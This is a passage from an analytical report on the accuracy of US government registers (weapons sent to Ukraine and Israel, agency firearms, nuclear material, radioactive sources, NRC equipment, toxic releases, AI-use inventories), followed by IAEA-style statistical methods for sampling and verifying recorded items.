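Nobody seems to have measured the overall accuracy of the self-reports. The State Department's inspector general reported in November 2023 that the department's bureaus were testing substitutes for in-person monitoring in Ukraine but had not designed formal evaluations of any of them. A different department ran those trials, but the lack of formal evaluation also affects the 12%. If American staff had chosen and counted a random sample of weapons in accessible depots, then compared the results with the latest Ukrainian report, they would have had at least a partial error rate.

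Staff in other embassies are also interested in self-reporting. The inspector general interviewed 13 of the offices that handle arms cooperation abroad, and 11 agreed that it could save time or money in peacetime. At one office, a senior official travelled to more than 50 locations a year. The follow-up recommends further analysis before any change and notes that staff would still have to visit storage sites and check some of the items themselves. This condition is right, because without some independent counts the department could not tell whether an ally's reports had become less accurate.

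### Losses and captured weapons

A separate evaluation from June 2024 looked at how American and Ukrainian officials handled reports of losses. The officials recorded losses of monitored weapons worth $62.2 million between March 2022 and November 2023, but many of the reports were late or incomplete. DoD OIG attributed this to inconsistent deadlines, inadequate guidance and too little time for Ukrainian investigations.

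The US command in Europe also did not consistently analyse the reports it received. The inspector general recommended that it review them for signs that an enemy might have captured a weapon. A register that gives every missing or destroyed weapon the same inactive status cannot distinguish a destroyed launcher, which is harmless, from a captured one, which could end up in a foreign laboratory. Both appear resolved in the overdue rate.

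A later report in the series, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025), covers what happens to the remains of such weapons. Deliveries have continued. The United States transported about 11,000 short tons of cargo in support of Ukraine between April and June 2026, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026). The 12% figure describes May 2024 and is not a reliable estimate of the current rate, because the stock has changed so much since then.

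### Weapons that arrived through other countries

The register was least reliable for American weapons that other governments had bought and then donated to Ukraine. The State Department must approve these donations, but the Defense Department must count the weapons. For each donated item, someone must remove a record from the donor's inventory and add it to Ukraine's.

DoD OIG sampled 175 donated items from the database and found no inventory data for 52 of them (30%). Staff had entered another 50 only after Ukrainian personnel had counted the item or some paperwork was found. Only 54 items had an initial count on their way into Ukraine or on arrival, including just one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample. In the separate sample of 173 recent items, only seven had no inventory information, and all seven were donations.

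The cause was poor coordination between organisations. Of the 13 arms cooperation offices the evaluators interviewed, nine had no part in donation decisions, and only two said they consistently heard about actual shipments. The State Department used to send its approvals to the agency that runs the database, but stopped because the documents introduced errors.

This gap can produce errors in both directions. If nobody reports a donation, the weapon may stay on the donor's inventory and be missing from Ukraine's, even though it is in Ukraine. The opposite may have happened with a group of Stinger missiles and launchers that staff added to Ukraine's inventory in September 2023. By May 2024, almost none of them had any inventory information, and the American office in the donor country believed that they had never left. If it was right, inspectors in Ukraine could not have found them. A register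 should record the approval of a transfer separately from the transfer itself, because an approved transfer may not have taken place.

The evaluators drew their sample from the database, so the sample could not include donated weapons that nobody had recorded there. GAO reported in August 2024 that defence officials often learned of a donation only when the weapons entered Ukraine, if at all. Counting the unlisted donations would require the donors' own delivery records.

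### The same programme in Israel

The war in Gaza, by contrast, seems to have weakened American monitoring of weapons in Israel. According to Defense News (2025), DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) found that the Defense Department had records for only 44% of the monitored items in November 2024, down from 69% before the war. The auditors attributed the gaps to staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel, and warned that sensitive technology could fall into hostile hands.

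Ukraine's 12% is the share of items that had records but were overdue for a count, while Israel's 56% is the share for which the department did not maintain records. The figures therefore do not show that Ukraine looks after its weapons better. They also reflect how well American officials did their monitoring, which the country holding the weapons only partly controls.

The comparison over time within Israel is more informative. The department lacked records for 31% of the items even before the war. The fighting worsened an existing problem, as it did with the night vision devices in Ukraine. A 2017 evaluation had also found that programme managers in two of four countries under the European command were not monitoring correctly.

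### Guns belonging to American agencies

Registers of an agency's own guns should be easier to keep, because the agency can usually order the employees who carry the guns to bring them in for counting. Audits have still found serious errors, though of different kinds.

Auditors whose work covered 12 US Customs and Border Protection sites identified 126 firearms that were not at their recorded address. These guns were not necessarily lost, but until one is found, an investigator cannot tell from the register whether it was stolen or someone forgot to record a transfer. The count alone also doesn't show how common the problem was, since 126 guns would be about 25% of the inventory if the sites should have held 500, but about 0.25% if they should have held 50,000.

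At the US Park Police, by contrast, the Interior Department's inspector general made unannounced visits and found hundreds of guns that were not on the force's inventory. Inspectors who checked only the listed guns could have found every one and missed the rest. Surprise also matters, because an armoury that expects inspectors has time to correct its list or move the unlisted guns. Those guns are also the easiest to steal, because no record will show that one is missing.

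At the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which enforces federal gun laws, auditors located the weapons they had sampled, but the ammunition records were wrong by almost 31,000 rounds.

The type of item probably explains much of the difference. A gun has a serial number and often one person responsible for it. Cartridges have no individual numbers and people use them constantly, so the recorded balance is right only if somebody writes down every box that leaves the store. Ukraine's fired missiles caused a similar problem because the army reported them only as totals, even though each had a serial number. For anything consumed in normal use, a register needs a reliable record of consumption as well as a count of what is left.

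### Error rates by type

The table gives the main results by type of error, along with the earlier findings on the Kabul garrison and the US nuclear regulator's guns.

| Type of error | Register | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count overdue | Ukraine, June 2023 | 60% of items, 59% by value |
| Count overdue | Ukraine, May 2024 | 12% of items, about 8% by value |
| Never counted | Ukraine, launchers from before October 2022 | 121 of 129 (94%) |
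| Never counted | Ukraine, items added October 2022 to February 2023 | 39 of 174 (22%) |
| No count on record | Ukraine, donations from other countries | 52 of 175 (30%) |
| Wrong date for next count | Ukraine, items added October 2022 to February 2023 | 73 of 174 (42%) |
| No monitoring record | Israel, November 2024 | 56% of items |
| Not at recorded location | Nuclear regulator, guns listed at headquarters | 15 of 17 (88%) |
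| Not at recorded location | Customs and Border Protection | 126 firearms |
| Wrong serial number | Nuclear regulator | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Present but unrecorded | Kabul garrison | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Present but unrecorded | Park Police | Hundreds of guns |
| Wrong quantity | Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | Almost 31,000 rounds |

Averaging these figures would not give a typical error rate for weapons registers. Even two samples from the same database can't simply be pooled. Adding the 129 launchers to the 174 later items gives 160 uncounted items out of 303, or 53%, but that rate describes neither group and depends on how many of each the inspector general chose to sample. Combining the samples properly would require weighting each by the number of weapons it represents, and the published report redacts those numbers.

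Auditors often choose sites where they expect trouble or where there is a large stock, and these sites may have much higher error rates than the rest. In Ukraine the bias could run the other way, because staff could only count weapons in places that were safe to visit, and a depot near Kyiv probably keeps better records than a frontline unit. Auditors can also find only the types of error they look for. The table has no rate for unlisted weapons in Ukraine because looking for them was difficult, so the missing rate doesn't show that there were none.

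The audits also define errors differently. If a gun is not at its recorded address but its owner can produce it the next day, one audit might count the record as an error and another might count it as correct. Sample sizes range from ten rifles in Kabul to 175 donated weapons.

Changes within one register are safer to interpret if the definition and method stay the same. Ukraine's overdue rates for June 2023 and May 2024 meet this condition reasonably well, because on both dates the database used the same time limits and the rules allowed Ukraine to count its own weapons. The Israeli figures from before and during the war may also meet it.

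## What audits of other tracked goods found

Weapons are durable and people sometimes want to steal them, and war caused many of the errors in their registers. Auditors and researchers have also tested American registers of nuclear materials, office equipment, pollution and AI software, whose holders work in peacetime and make errors for other reasons. Some of the same errors recur in these registers, but the audits traced hardly any of them to theft.

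### Nuclear material on loan

Since the 1950s, the US Department of Energy and its predecessors have lent uranium, plutonium and other nuclear materials to universities, companies and other agencies. The government tracks them in the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, a database that the department runs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses. It records quantities more than individual objects. Each holder has a balance for each material, which shipments increase or reduce.

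The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Accounting for Government-Owned Nuclear Materials Provided to Non-Department Domestic Facilities* (2001) found negative balances in 180 of the 1,050 records for American licensees, or 17%. A negative balance would mean that a licensee had returned more material than it received. Officials thought wrong ownership codes were the cause, and the auditors confirmed this at the one licensee they visited.

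Suppose a plant holds 5 kg of the government's uranium and 20 kg of its own. It ships out its own 20 kg, but a clerk enters the code for government property. The government's recorded balance falls to −15 kg and the plant's stays at 20 kg, so the combined total of 5 kg is still correct.

These mistakes were easy to spot because they produced negative balances. If the plant had shipped only 3 kg under the wrong code, the government's balance would have dropped to a plausible 2 kg. The 17% therefore probably understates how many records contained a coding error. For depleted uranium, the negative entries totaled about 4,220 tonnes, more than the roughly 3,000 tonnes that the database recorded as held by licensees.

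The database also listed plutonium at two plants that no longer existed, and it omitted some existing material. In 1989 the NRC retrieved a plutonium source from an unsecured area of a high school, whose staff did not know it was there. An older registry had listed the source, but the government shut that registry in 1984 without moving its contents into the main database.

The auditors found no sign that anyone had diverted or misused material. In the 1990s the NRC had also followed up 108 plutonium sources whose records did not show where they were, and it concluded that all 108 had been disposed of properly. The NRC could only learn this by investigating, because the records were too poor to show whether the plutonium had been lost.

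In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy (DOE) asked licensees to confirm their balances of nuclear material, then changed the database to match the answers. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Management of Nuclear Materials Provided to Domestic Licensees* (2009) examined the results at 40 facilities. For those facilities alone, DOE had written off 20,580 grams of enriched uranium, 45 grams of plutonium and about 194 tonnes of natural and depleted uranium without finding out what had happened to the material.

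Much of this material had gone to waste-processing companies, so it was most likely disposed of. But as with the missiles that Ukraine reported as fired, accepting the holder's word removed both the discrepancy and the reason to investigate. Officials responded that lost records and poor reporting by the facilities had most likely caused the gaps, and that the department had no authority to count stock on site. The inspector general pointed out that the department owned the material and that regulations already required it to get written confirmation every year.

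When a 32-gram plutonium source moved from one college to another in 1986, nobody reported the transfer, and both colleges' records were left wrong. The first college explained the move when officials asked in 2001, but a faulty entry kept the source on its balance until 2004. Nobody added the source to the second college's balance. Auditors found it in a storage area there, and it was still missing from the database in July 2008.

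The department could not accurately account for material at 15 of the 40 facilities (37.5%). The auditors chose the 40 by judgement, so this percentage is not an estimate for all holders. If all 40 were among the 101 facilities that held such material in September 2007, the share of the 101 with this problem could be anywhere from 15% to 75%.

The 2009 audit blamed these failures on unclear guidance and a lack of regular checks. The department had begun requiring periodic confirmations in August 2006 but had not carried out any since the exercise in 2004. Lack of money does not seem to explain the failures. Route Fifty's *Nuclear safety agency rejects IT audit* (2002) reports that the department was spending $217 million a year on about 50 nuclear-material tracking systems that were not fully integrated.

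### Radioactive sources

Sealed radioactive sources have serial numbers, so a register of them can avoid some of the problems of accounting for bulk material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had to decide what counted as one source. Before it opened the National Source Tracking System in December 2008, it generally knew what its licensees were allowed to hold but not what they had. A one-off survey begun in November 2003 put about 3,600 of the more dangerous sources into an interim database.

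According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Development of the National Source Tracking System* (2006), staff believed the true number of sources was about 75,000. They attributed much of the interim database's shortfall to the unit of counting. The database counted an irradiator (a machine that exposes blood or other materials to radiation) as one source, but a single machine could contain over 1,500. At 1,500 sources each, 48 machines would account for the entire shortfall.

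One staff member thought the interim data were probably accurate to within a factor of ten, but ten times 3,600 is 36,000, less than half the estimate of 75,000. The NRC has since reported more than 77,000 sources in the permanent system, which suggests that the estimate was about right.

The American register also leaves out sources below a threshold. It tracks only categories 1 and 2 on an international scale that runs from 1, the most dangerous, to 5. For cobalt-60, category 2 starts at about 8 curies (a unit of radioactivity), so the register would include a single 10-curie source but not a shipment of fifty 7-curie sources, which total 350 curies. The NRC's import rule added up the sources in a shipment, so an importer would have had to report those fifty at the border, but nobody would have tracked them nationally after that.

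The auditors worried that terrorists could deliberately buy radioactive sources just below the tracking threshold. In 2005 GAO also reported that nearly all the sites where the Energy Department had recovered unwanted sources held individual sources too weak for the planned system to track, though their combined radioactivity justified recovering them.

The NRC defended the threshold, saying that it already controlled category 3 sources through licensing and inspection. But GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023) notes that the NRC cannot easily determine how many category 3 to 5 sources exist or where they are, even though a category 3 source can permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours. A GAO proposal that Congress require category 3 sources to be tracked was still open in February 2026. France, by contrast, tracked all five categories at the time of the 2006 audit.

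Once the permanent system was running, the main problem was late data. Because both parties report each transfer, the software can list shipments with no reported receipt. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) found that in December 2009, 106 of 560 transfers (19%) had lacked a receipt for at least six months. In an April 2010 report, 242 of 1,276 (19%) had lacked one for at least 30 days.

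NRC staff said they had no reports of lost or missing tracked sources at the time. Some receipts had not yet been entered, and some recorded shipments had never happened. Other shipment records were duplicates, which could arise when the recipient reported before the sender. The recipient then had to create a placeholder for the shipment, and the sender's later report created a second shipment with no receipt.

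The auditors traced most of this to manual data entry. Many licensees had trouble with the smart cards needed for online access, and by May 2010 only about 41% had a user who could log in. A contractor processed about 70% of the transactions in December 2009, often from faxes, some of which arrived blank or illegible.

As with the overdue weapons in Ukraine, a missing receipt does not mean the item is missing. A regulator should still take the overdue list seriously, because if one of the 242 shipments had gone astray, its record would have looked the same as the other 241, and staff would have had to clear them all to find it.

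### Office equipment at the NRC

An audit of the NRC's own equipment records gives the most reliable error rates among these cases because it used random samples. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Capitalized Property* (2007) examined a register of almost 16,000 items costing less than $50,000 each, such as laptops and cameras. The auditors arrived unannounced at headquarters and two regional offices and checked whether each sampled item was in its recorded building and room.

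| Site | Items with the wrong location | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 37.5% | 31.6% to 43.5% |
| Region III | 6.1% | 0.3% to 11.8% |
| Region IV | 17.1% | 8.3% to 26.0% |

The correct range for the error rate in headquarters records is 32–44%. World Nuclear News reported 38–44%, apparently because it combined the rounded estimate with the top of the interval. The widths of these intervals suggest that the auditors sampled about 250 items at headquarters and nearly 70 in each region, so Region III's error rate probably reflects errors in about four items.

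Staff in the two regions later found all the missing items, as auditors had found the 48 guns discussed earlier. For 45 of the guns, the auditors relied on the records of the NRC's Office of Investigations, which used the guns. Those records were evidently more accurate than the central register about where the guns were.

The auditors also compared the register with a list of former staff. Of the 366 employees who had left in an 18-month period, 39 (about 11%) still had a total of 106 items of equipment assigned to them. This comparison takes little work and needs no visits. It can't show whether a former employee took a laptop home or a colleague now has it, but it produces a short list of items to look for.

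Several causes had little to do with the software. Responsibility for the register had passed through three divisions since 1999. Only 24 of 69 property custodians had performance standards that covered this work. The NRC also measured accuracy only after staff had reconciled the records, so managers never saw the original error rate.

The agency's reporting rules also made theft hard to detect. In fiscal years 2005 and 2006, staff filed about 130 reports of missing property but only two of suspected theft. Staff had to notify the inspector general only if they suspected theft, and the auditors believed this led staff to describe most cases as simple losses. The low number of theft reports is therefore weak evidence that theft was rare.

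The auditors also thought that the register contained too many cheap items. Raising the minimum value for ordinary equipment from $500 to $1,000 would remove 4,485 items and still cover 84% of the value, leaving custodians more time for the rest. By 2026 the NRC Office of the Inspector General was referring to a $2,500 threshold. The Office's *Status of Recommendations* (2024) lists all seven recommendations from a later audit of the property programme, in 2020, as closed. Closing them does not establish that the error rate has fallen, which would take another random sample.

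### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory is a register in which American industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Auditors cannot measure last year's gas emissions again the way they can recount laptops in a storeroom. Plants also have a reason to report low figures, because high ones attract regulators and bad publicity.

Many of the figures are calculations. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe plants that estimate a release by subtracting the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought. A small error in either amount can cause a large error in the estimate. If a plant buys 1,000 tonnes and its products contain 990, it reports a release of 10 tonnes. If the purchase figure is off by up to 1%, the true release could be anywhere from zero to 20 tonnes.

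The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks plants' Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) reports for potential errors and contacts the plants about them, according to *TRI Data Quality*, which describes the agency's procedures as of 2017. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA air monitors. Where plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

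Air monitors are a useful check on plants' reported emissions because the plants do not control them. But a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from businesses that don't have to report. If the reporting plants cause 40% of the local concentration and halve their emissions, the concentration falls by only 20%. Wind and distance from the plant also affect the readings. A mismatch between readings and reports across many places is a good reason to doubt the reported trend, but it doesn't identify which plant gave a false figure.

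Marchi and Hamilton's other test looks at first digits. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or about 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. If the first digits of a chemical's monitored concentrations follow a similar declining pattern, those of its reported emissions should too. People who invent numbers often spread the first digits too evenly.

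The test needs a lot of data. Suppose plants invent 10% of 1,000 reports, and the invented figures begin with each digit from 1 to 9 equally often. About 282 of the 1,000 reports would then begin with 1, compared with about 301 if none were invented. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 15, so a difference of 19 is weak evidence. With 10,000 reports, the counts would be about 2,820 and 3,010, and chance would typically move them by only about 46. An auditor could then detect that some reports were invented, but not which ones.

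A first-digit test cannot detect proportional under-reporting. If every plant reported exactly half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, just as they do after a conversion from pounds to kilograms. A poor fit can also have innocent causes, such as rounding or many plants using the same formula. The test is therefore best used to choose which chemicals or industries to inspect.

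Later digit tests were more favourable to the inventory. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) reached its conclusion by applying Benford's law to lead reports over time. Researchers have also found that the inventory's release and disposal data fit the law overall, and took this as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread. The fit is mildly reassuring about invented numbers, but plants could still have understated their emissions by a constant proportion without the tests detecting it.

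### Lists of AI uses

Many US government agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. GAO's 2023 review found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had filed them. Some entries lacked required details, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Omissions can also occur after an agency has reported, as they did in the merged list of NASA's uses.

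A list of AI uses can be wrong even if nothing has gone missing. If five offices use the same chatbot to summarise letters, one agency might record one use and another might record five. One might include its spam filter while another leaves it out. An inspector cannot settle these differences by visiting the offices, because the two agencies would disagree about the count even if they agreed on every fact.

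The same problem affects comparisons over time. A longer inventory might mean that an agency uses more AI, that its staff have got better at reporting it, or that the definition has widened. Publishing the definition with a few borderline examples would help. So would comparing the inventory with software contracts, although these might not cover free tools or software written by the agency's own staff.

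### How the cases differ

| Register | What it counts | Copied or consumed? | Who gains from an error? | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material on loan | Weight held by each licensee | Processed, mixed and thrown away | A holder with an unexplained shortage | The supplier's shipping records |
| Radioactive sources | Numbered capsules | Neither, though they decay | A holder that has lost a source | The other party's transfer report |
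| NRC equipment | Numbered items and their rooms | Neither | Someone who keeps an item | Invoices and lists of former staff |
| Toxic releases | Estimated amounts released | Dispersed at once | A plant that reports too little | Air monitors and purchase records |
| AI uses | Activities that meet a definition | Software is easy to copy | An agency that wants less scrutiny, or one that wants to look modern | Contracts and the agency's own website |

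The largest discrepancy in any of these registers, between 3,600 sources and 75,000, arose mostly because the counts used different units. Weapons registers have less trouble with this because each rifle is clearly one unit. For goods that come inside other goods, the authority should define the unit before collecting data and ask for the number of both containers and the items in them.

Thresholds are harder to set. The property auditors wanted a higher threshold so that staff could concentrate on valuable items, while the auditors of radioactive sources asked the NRC to consider tracking weaker ones. Both positions make sense, because fifty weak sources in one room can be a serious hazard, whereas cheap chairs are no more dangerous together than apart. If items become more dangerous in combination, the register should have a threshold for a holder's total as well as for each item.

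Incentives affect the direction of the errors. The NRC's custodians gained nothing by recording a laptop in the wrong room, so their mistakes probably had little effect on the total laptop count. Plants that report emissions all benefit from reporting low figures, so their errors are unlikely to cancel out.

Outside records were most useful when they described the same individual item as the register entry. A missing receipt identifies one numbered source, and auditors can use a list of former employees to trace particular laptops. An air monitor is more independent of the holder than either record, but its readings cover a whole neighbourhood rather than a single item.

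Some registers did reasonably well. Region III used the same property database and rules as NRC headquarters, but its error rate was about a sixth as high. Even with the small sample, the intervals for the two rates are far apart. Because the offices shared rules and software, the difference must come from something local, such as how often people moved offices or how carefully a custodian worked. Two of the Air Force property systems mentioned earlier did even better.

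## Checking that recorded items exist

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks governments' declarations of uranium and plutonium by random sampling, as auditors did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's equipment. The agency has worked out the approach in detail, and most of its methods apply to anything people can count. The methods test whether recorded items exist, but not whether the record leaves items out.

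### The order of work

A check of existence has six steps, and the order matters.

1. Freeze the register at a date. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, describes how staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lock the accounting software before a count so that nobody can enter a transaction. Without a freeze, a holder could explain any absent item as a transfer that someone was about to record.
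2. Divide the register into strata, which are groups of similar items, so that the more dangerous groups can get closer checks.
3. Draw items at random from each stratum of the frozen list. An inspector who walks round a store and picks whatever catches the eye is not doing this. The international standard for plant-health inspections, IPPC's *ISPM No. 31*, classes such haphazard sampling as non-statistical, along with sampling for convenience.
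4. See each item. The list at Los Alamos gives each item's location, identity and seal number. If an item is hard to reach, inspectors should not accept another in its place, because the holder may have a reason for offering the substitute.
5. Test that the item is genuine.
6. Explain every discrepancy, and only then estimate how much of the register is wrong.

A holder with two sites could still move items after the records are frozen and show inspectors the same stock at both. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing. The IAEA sometimes guards against it by inspecting several sites at the same time or within a short period.

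### How many items to check

Suppose that *D* of the *N* records in a register are false. If inspectors check *n* items at random, they miss any particular false one with probability 1 − *n/N*, and they miss all *D* with a probability of about (1 − *n/N*)^*D*. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, gives *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), which is the basic formula in the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The agency's statistical manual for inspectors, IAEA (1982), also has a closer approximation. In the notation used here, it is

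*n* ≈ (1 − β^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*D* − 1)/2), rounded up.

The correction at the end arises because inspectors do not check the same item twice. With 10,000 records and β = 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| False records | Share of register | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

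The share of false records affects the required sample size far more than the size of the register does. According to Wendelberger's exact calculations, detecting a false share of 3% takes 99 checks whether the population is 15,000 items or 10 million. Small registers need a larger share of their items checked. For a population of 100 items with 3 false ones, his table and the formula above both give 63 checks.

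Calculating the sample size exactly rather than approximately makes little difference. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr found that an exact method needs at most three fewer samples than the IAEA's approximate formula in all cases relevant to the agency's inspections.

The choice of *D* matters much more. The IAEA calculates it by dividing the amount of material whose loss would be serious by the amount in each item. In one of the manual's examples, a store holds 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the amount of concern is 1,500 kg. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so inspectors need to check 470. A weapons regulator could similarly set *D* to the number of missing missiles that would be serious, but if that number is one, sampling saves almost no work.

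This calculation treats all items in a stratum as equal. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when they are not. Suppose each record in a register describes a crate holding between 1 and 50 rifles. A thief who wants 100 rifles could empty two of the largest crates. The regulator should therefore put the large crates in their own stratum and check most or all of them.

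Inspectors sometimes aim for less than 95%. The IAEA's common levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which would require 23, 69 and 227 checks in the example with 100 false records. At the 20% level, a single inspection would probably miss all the false records. If the same ones stayed in the register for five inspections, each with a fresh random sample, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 67%.

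Dividing the register into strata can save many checks. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 items are especially dangerous, and the regulator wants a 95% chance of finding a false record if as few as 10 of those are false. That would take 2,588 checks if the sample were drawn from the whole register, but only 258 if it were drawn from the dangerous stratum. Another 294 checks would give the same chance of finding a false record among the other 9,000 items if 90 of them (1%) were false, bringing the total to 552. Los Alamos uses a similar approach, with samples of up to 99, 59 and 29 items for progressively less sensitive categories of material.

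A thief might try to defeat this by spreading the theft across strata. The manual shows why that does not help much if inspectors size every stratum's sample for the same total loss. In one example, a thief takes 400 kg of uranium from one stratum, 1,000 kg from another and 100 kg from a third. The chances of missing the theft in each stratum are 45%, 14% and 81%, but the chance of missing it in all three is their product, 4.9%.

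### False items that pass inspection

The 294 checks give the planned chance of detection only if inspectors notice every false item they examine. The recognition rate is the probability that an inspector who examines a false or missing item notices that something is wrong. The IAEA calls this the identification probability and warns in its glossary that it can make the actual chance of detection lower than planned.

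If inspectors recognise only one in five of the false items they examine, the chance that they catch a particular false item is 2.94% × 20%, or 0.588%. With 100 false items, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00588)^100, or about 44.6%. Raising that chance back to 95% would take about 1,475 checks, five times as many.

If only 10 of the 10,000 items were false, inspectors who checked every item would still have less than a 95% chance of finding at least one false item. With a 0.8 chance of overlooking each false item, they would have a 0.8^10, or 11%, chance of overlooking all ten.

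These figures also assume that inspectors have a separate one-in-five chance of recognising each false item. In practice, inspectors may miss several items for the same reason. Suppose one inspector in five knows how to spot a certain replica, and a single inspector does all 294 checks. The chance of detecting any false items is then 20% × 95%, or 19%. If the replica always passes the test, no sample is large enough to detect it.

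Regulators should therefore measure the recognition rate by planting known replicas among genuine items and counting how many their inspectors catch. A small trial gives only a rough estimate, because an inspector who spots all 10 planted replicas could still have a true recognition rate as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). The trial should also include several inspectors, because people can differ widely. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, which studied a medical task, used a statistical model to estimate that individual reviewers recognised between 6% and 93% of true adverse events, with an average of 65%.

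### A sample with no errors

If *n* random checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No errors in 300 checks means an error rate below about 1%, because if 1% of the records were false, the chance that 300 checks would find none of them is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

A rate below 1% can still leave many false records, up to about 100 in a register of 10,000 and about 10,000 in a register of a million.

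*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use the same rule when a trial shows no case of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that readers of a "no events" result should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a register, thoroughness is measured by the recognition rate, *r*, and the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). If inspectors catch one false item in five, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 5%.

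The rule applies only when inspectors find no errors. A single error in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%. Items that the holder can't produce also count as errors until someone finds them. If inspectors see 290 good items and the holder says the other 10 are away for repair, the regulator can't report a sample of 290 with no errors. If all 10 turned out to be missing, the limit would be about 5.6%.

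### False items at the same site

Travel is expensive, so a regulator may want to visit a few sites and check everything there, but this can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose that a register lists 100 items at each of 100 sites, and that the only false items are the 100 listed at one site. The regulator can afford 300 checks, and its inspectors make no mistakes.

| How inspectors use 300 checks | Chance of finding a false item |
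|---|---|
| All 100 items at 3 random sites | 3% |
| 10 random items at each of 30 random sites | 30% |
| 300 random items from the whole register | 95% |
| 3 random items at each of the 100 sites | 100% |

If every site had one false item instead, the plan at the top of the table would be certain to succeed. The regulator rarely knows in advance how false items are distributed across sites, but has good reason to expect clusters, because one careless clerk or dishonest manager can affect every record at a site, as the differences between the NRC's offices suggest.

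A common measure of the loss is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items checked per site and ρ measures how alike the records at one site are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2 and inspectors check 10 items at each of 30 sites, the design effect is 2.8, so the 300 checks give about as much information as 107 independent ones. If none of the 300 finds an error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.8% on the error rate. If the records at each site are either all correct or all wrong, ρ is 1 and the 300 checks give only as much information as 30 independent ones.

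Swedish vets looking for a type of *Salmonella* in sheep first calculated how many herds to visit. *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* describes a population of 409,181 sheep in 14,821 herds. The vets wanted to be 95% confident of detecting the infection if 1% of herds had it. They needed 315 herds, assuming that their tests would identify an infected herd 95% of the time, and they added half as many again because some farmers would not respond. They drew half of the herds from those with more than 30 sheep, although only a fifth of all herds were that large, because getting rid of an infection costs much more in a large herd.

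A regulator can sample sites in two stages, the way animal disease surveys sample herds. It first decides how many sites to visit, then how many items to check at each one to have a good chance of recognising a site with unreliable records. The IAEA has similar two-stage plans for items in containers.

### Ways to identify an item

An inspector who finds an object at the recorded location still has to decide whether it is the recorded object.

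| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label or barcode | A scanner and a few seconds per item | A label moved or copied to another object |
| Engraved serial number | Some minutes, or longer if the inspector must open a casing | A replica with a copied number; missing parts |
| Tamper-evident seal | A trusted check of the contents before sealing; quick checks afterwards | Contents that were wrong from the start; a copied seal |
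| Weight | A scale and a reliable reference weight | A replica of the right weight; small removals |
| Functional test | Skilled staff, equipment and time out of use | A working substitute of the same model |
| Cryptographic identity | A secret key built in at manufacture; quick checks afterwards | A copied key; a genuine device answering from elsewhere |

Labels are good for finding honest mistakes, but they can fall off, as they did from night vision devices in Ukraine. An engraved number lasts longer and is harder to alter. Neither proves an item's identity, since two different weapons in Afghanistan had the same serial number without any sign of fraud.

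A seal is a tag, wire or sticker that shows damage if someone opens the container. Seals are useful mainly because they let inspectors rely on an earlier check of the contents. At Los Alamos, staff look at every item outside one vault and confirm that any seal is intact, but they take new measurements only from a sample of the unsealed items. Sealing suits stored goods better than equipment in daily use, because each use breaks the seal. IAEA inspectors treat a seal as a yes-or-no test, and people who plan samples often assume that such tests are never wrong. That assumption is risky if the holder of the items can obtain blank seals.

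Weight and other measurements can show that part of an item is missing. The crudest test in the IAEA's manual is tipping a container to feel whether it is about as heavy as it should be. This might reveal a container that is less than half full, so a thief could take slightly under half from each and escape notice. But the thief would then have to open at least twice as many containers as if they emptied each one, so a random sample would be more likely to include one of them.

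The manual uses this to combine quick checks with precise measurements. In the store of 12,000 containers, 470 quick checks would be enough to detect emptied containers. If the quick check misses removals of up to 20%, a thief who stays within that limit must tamper with at least 375 containers to get 1,500 kg, and precise measurements of 96 containers should find one of those. Nuclear Engineering International gives typical uncertainties of 1–10% for measurements that leave nuclear material intact and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis of samples.

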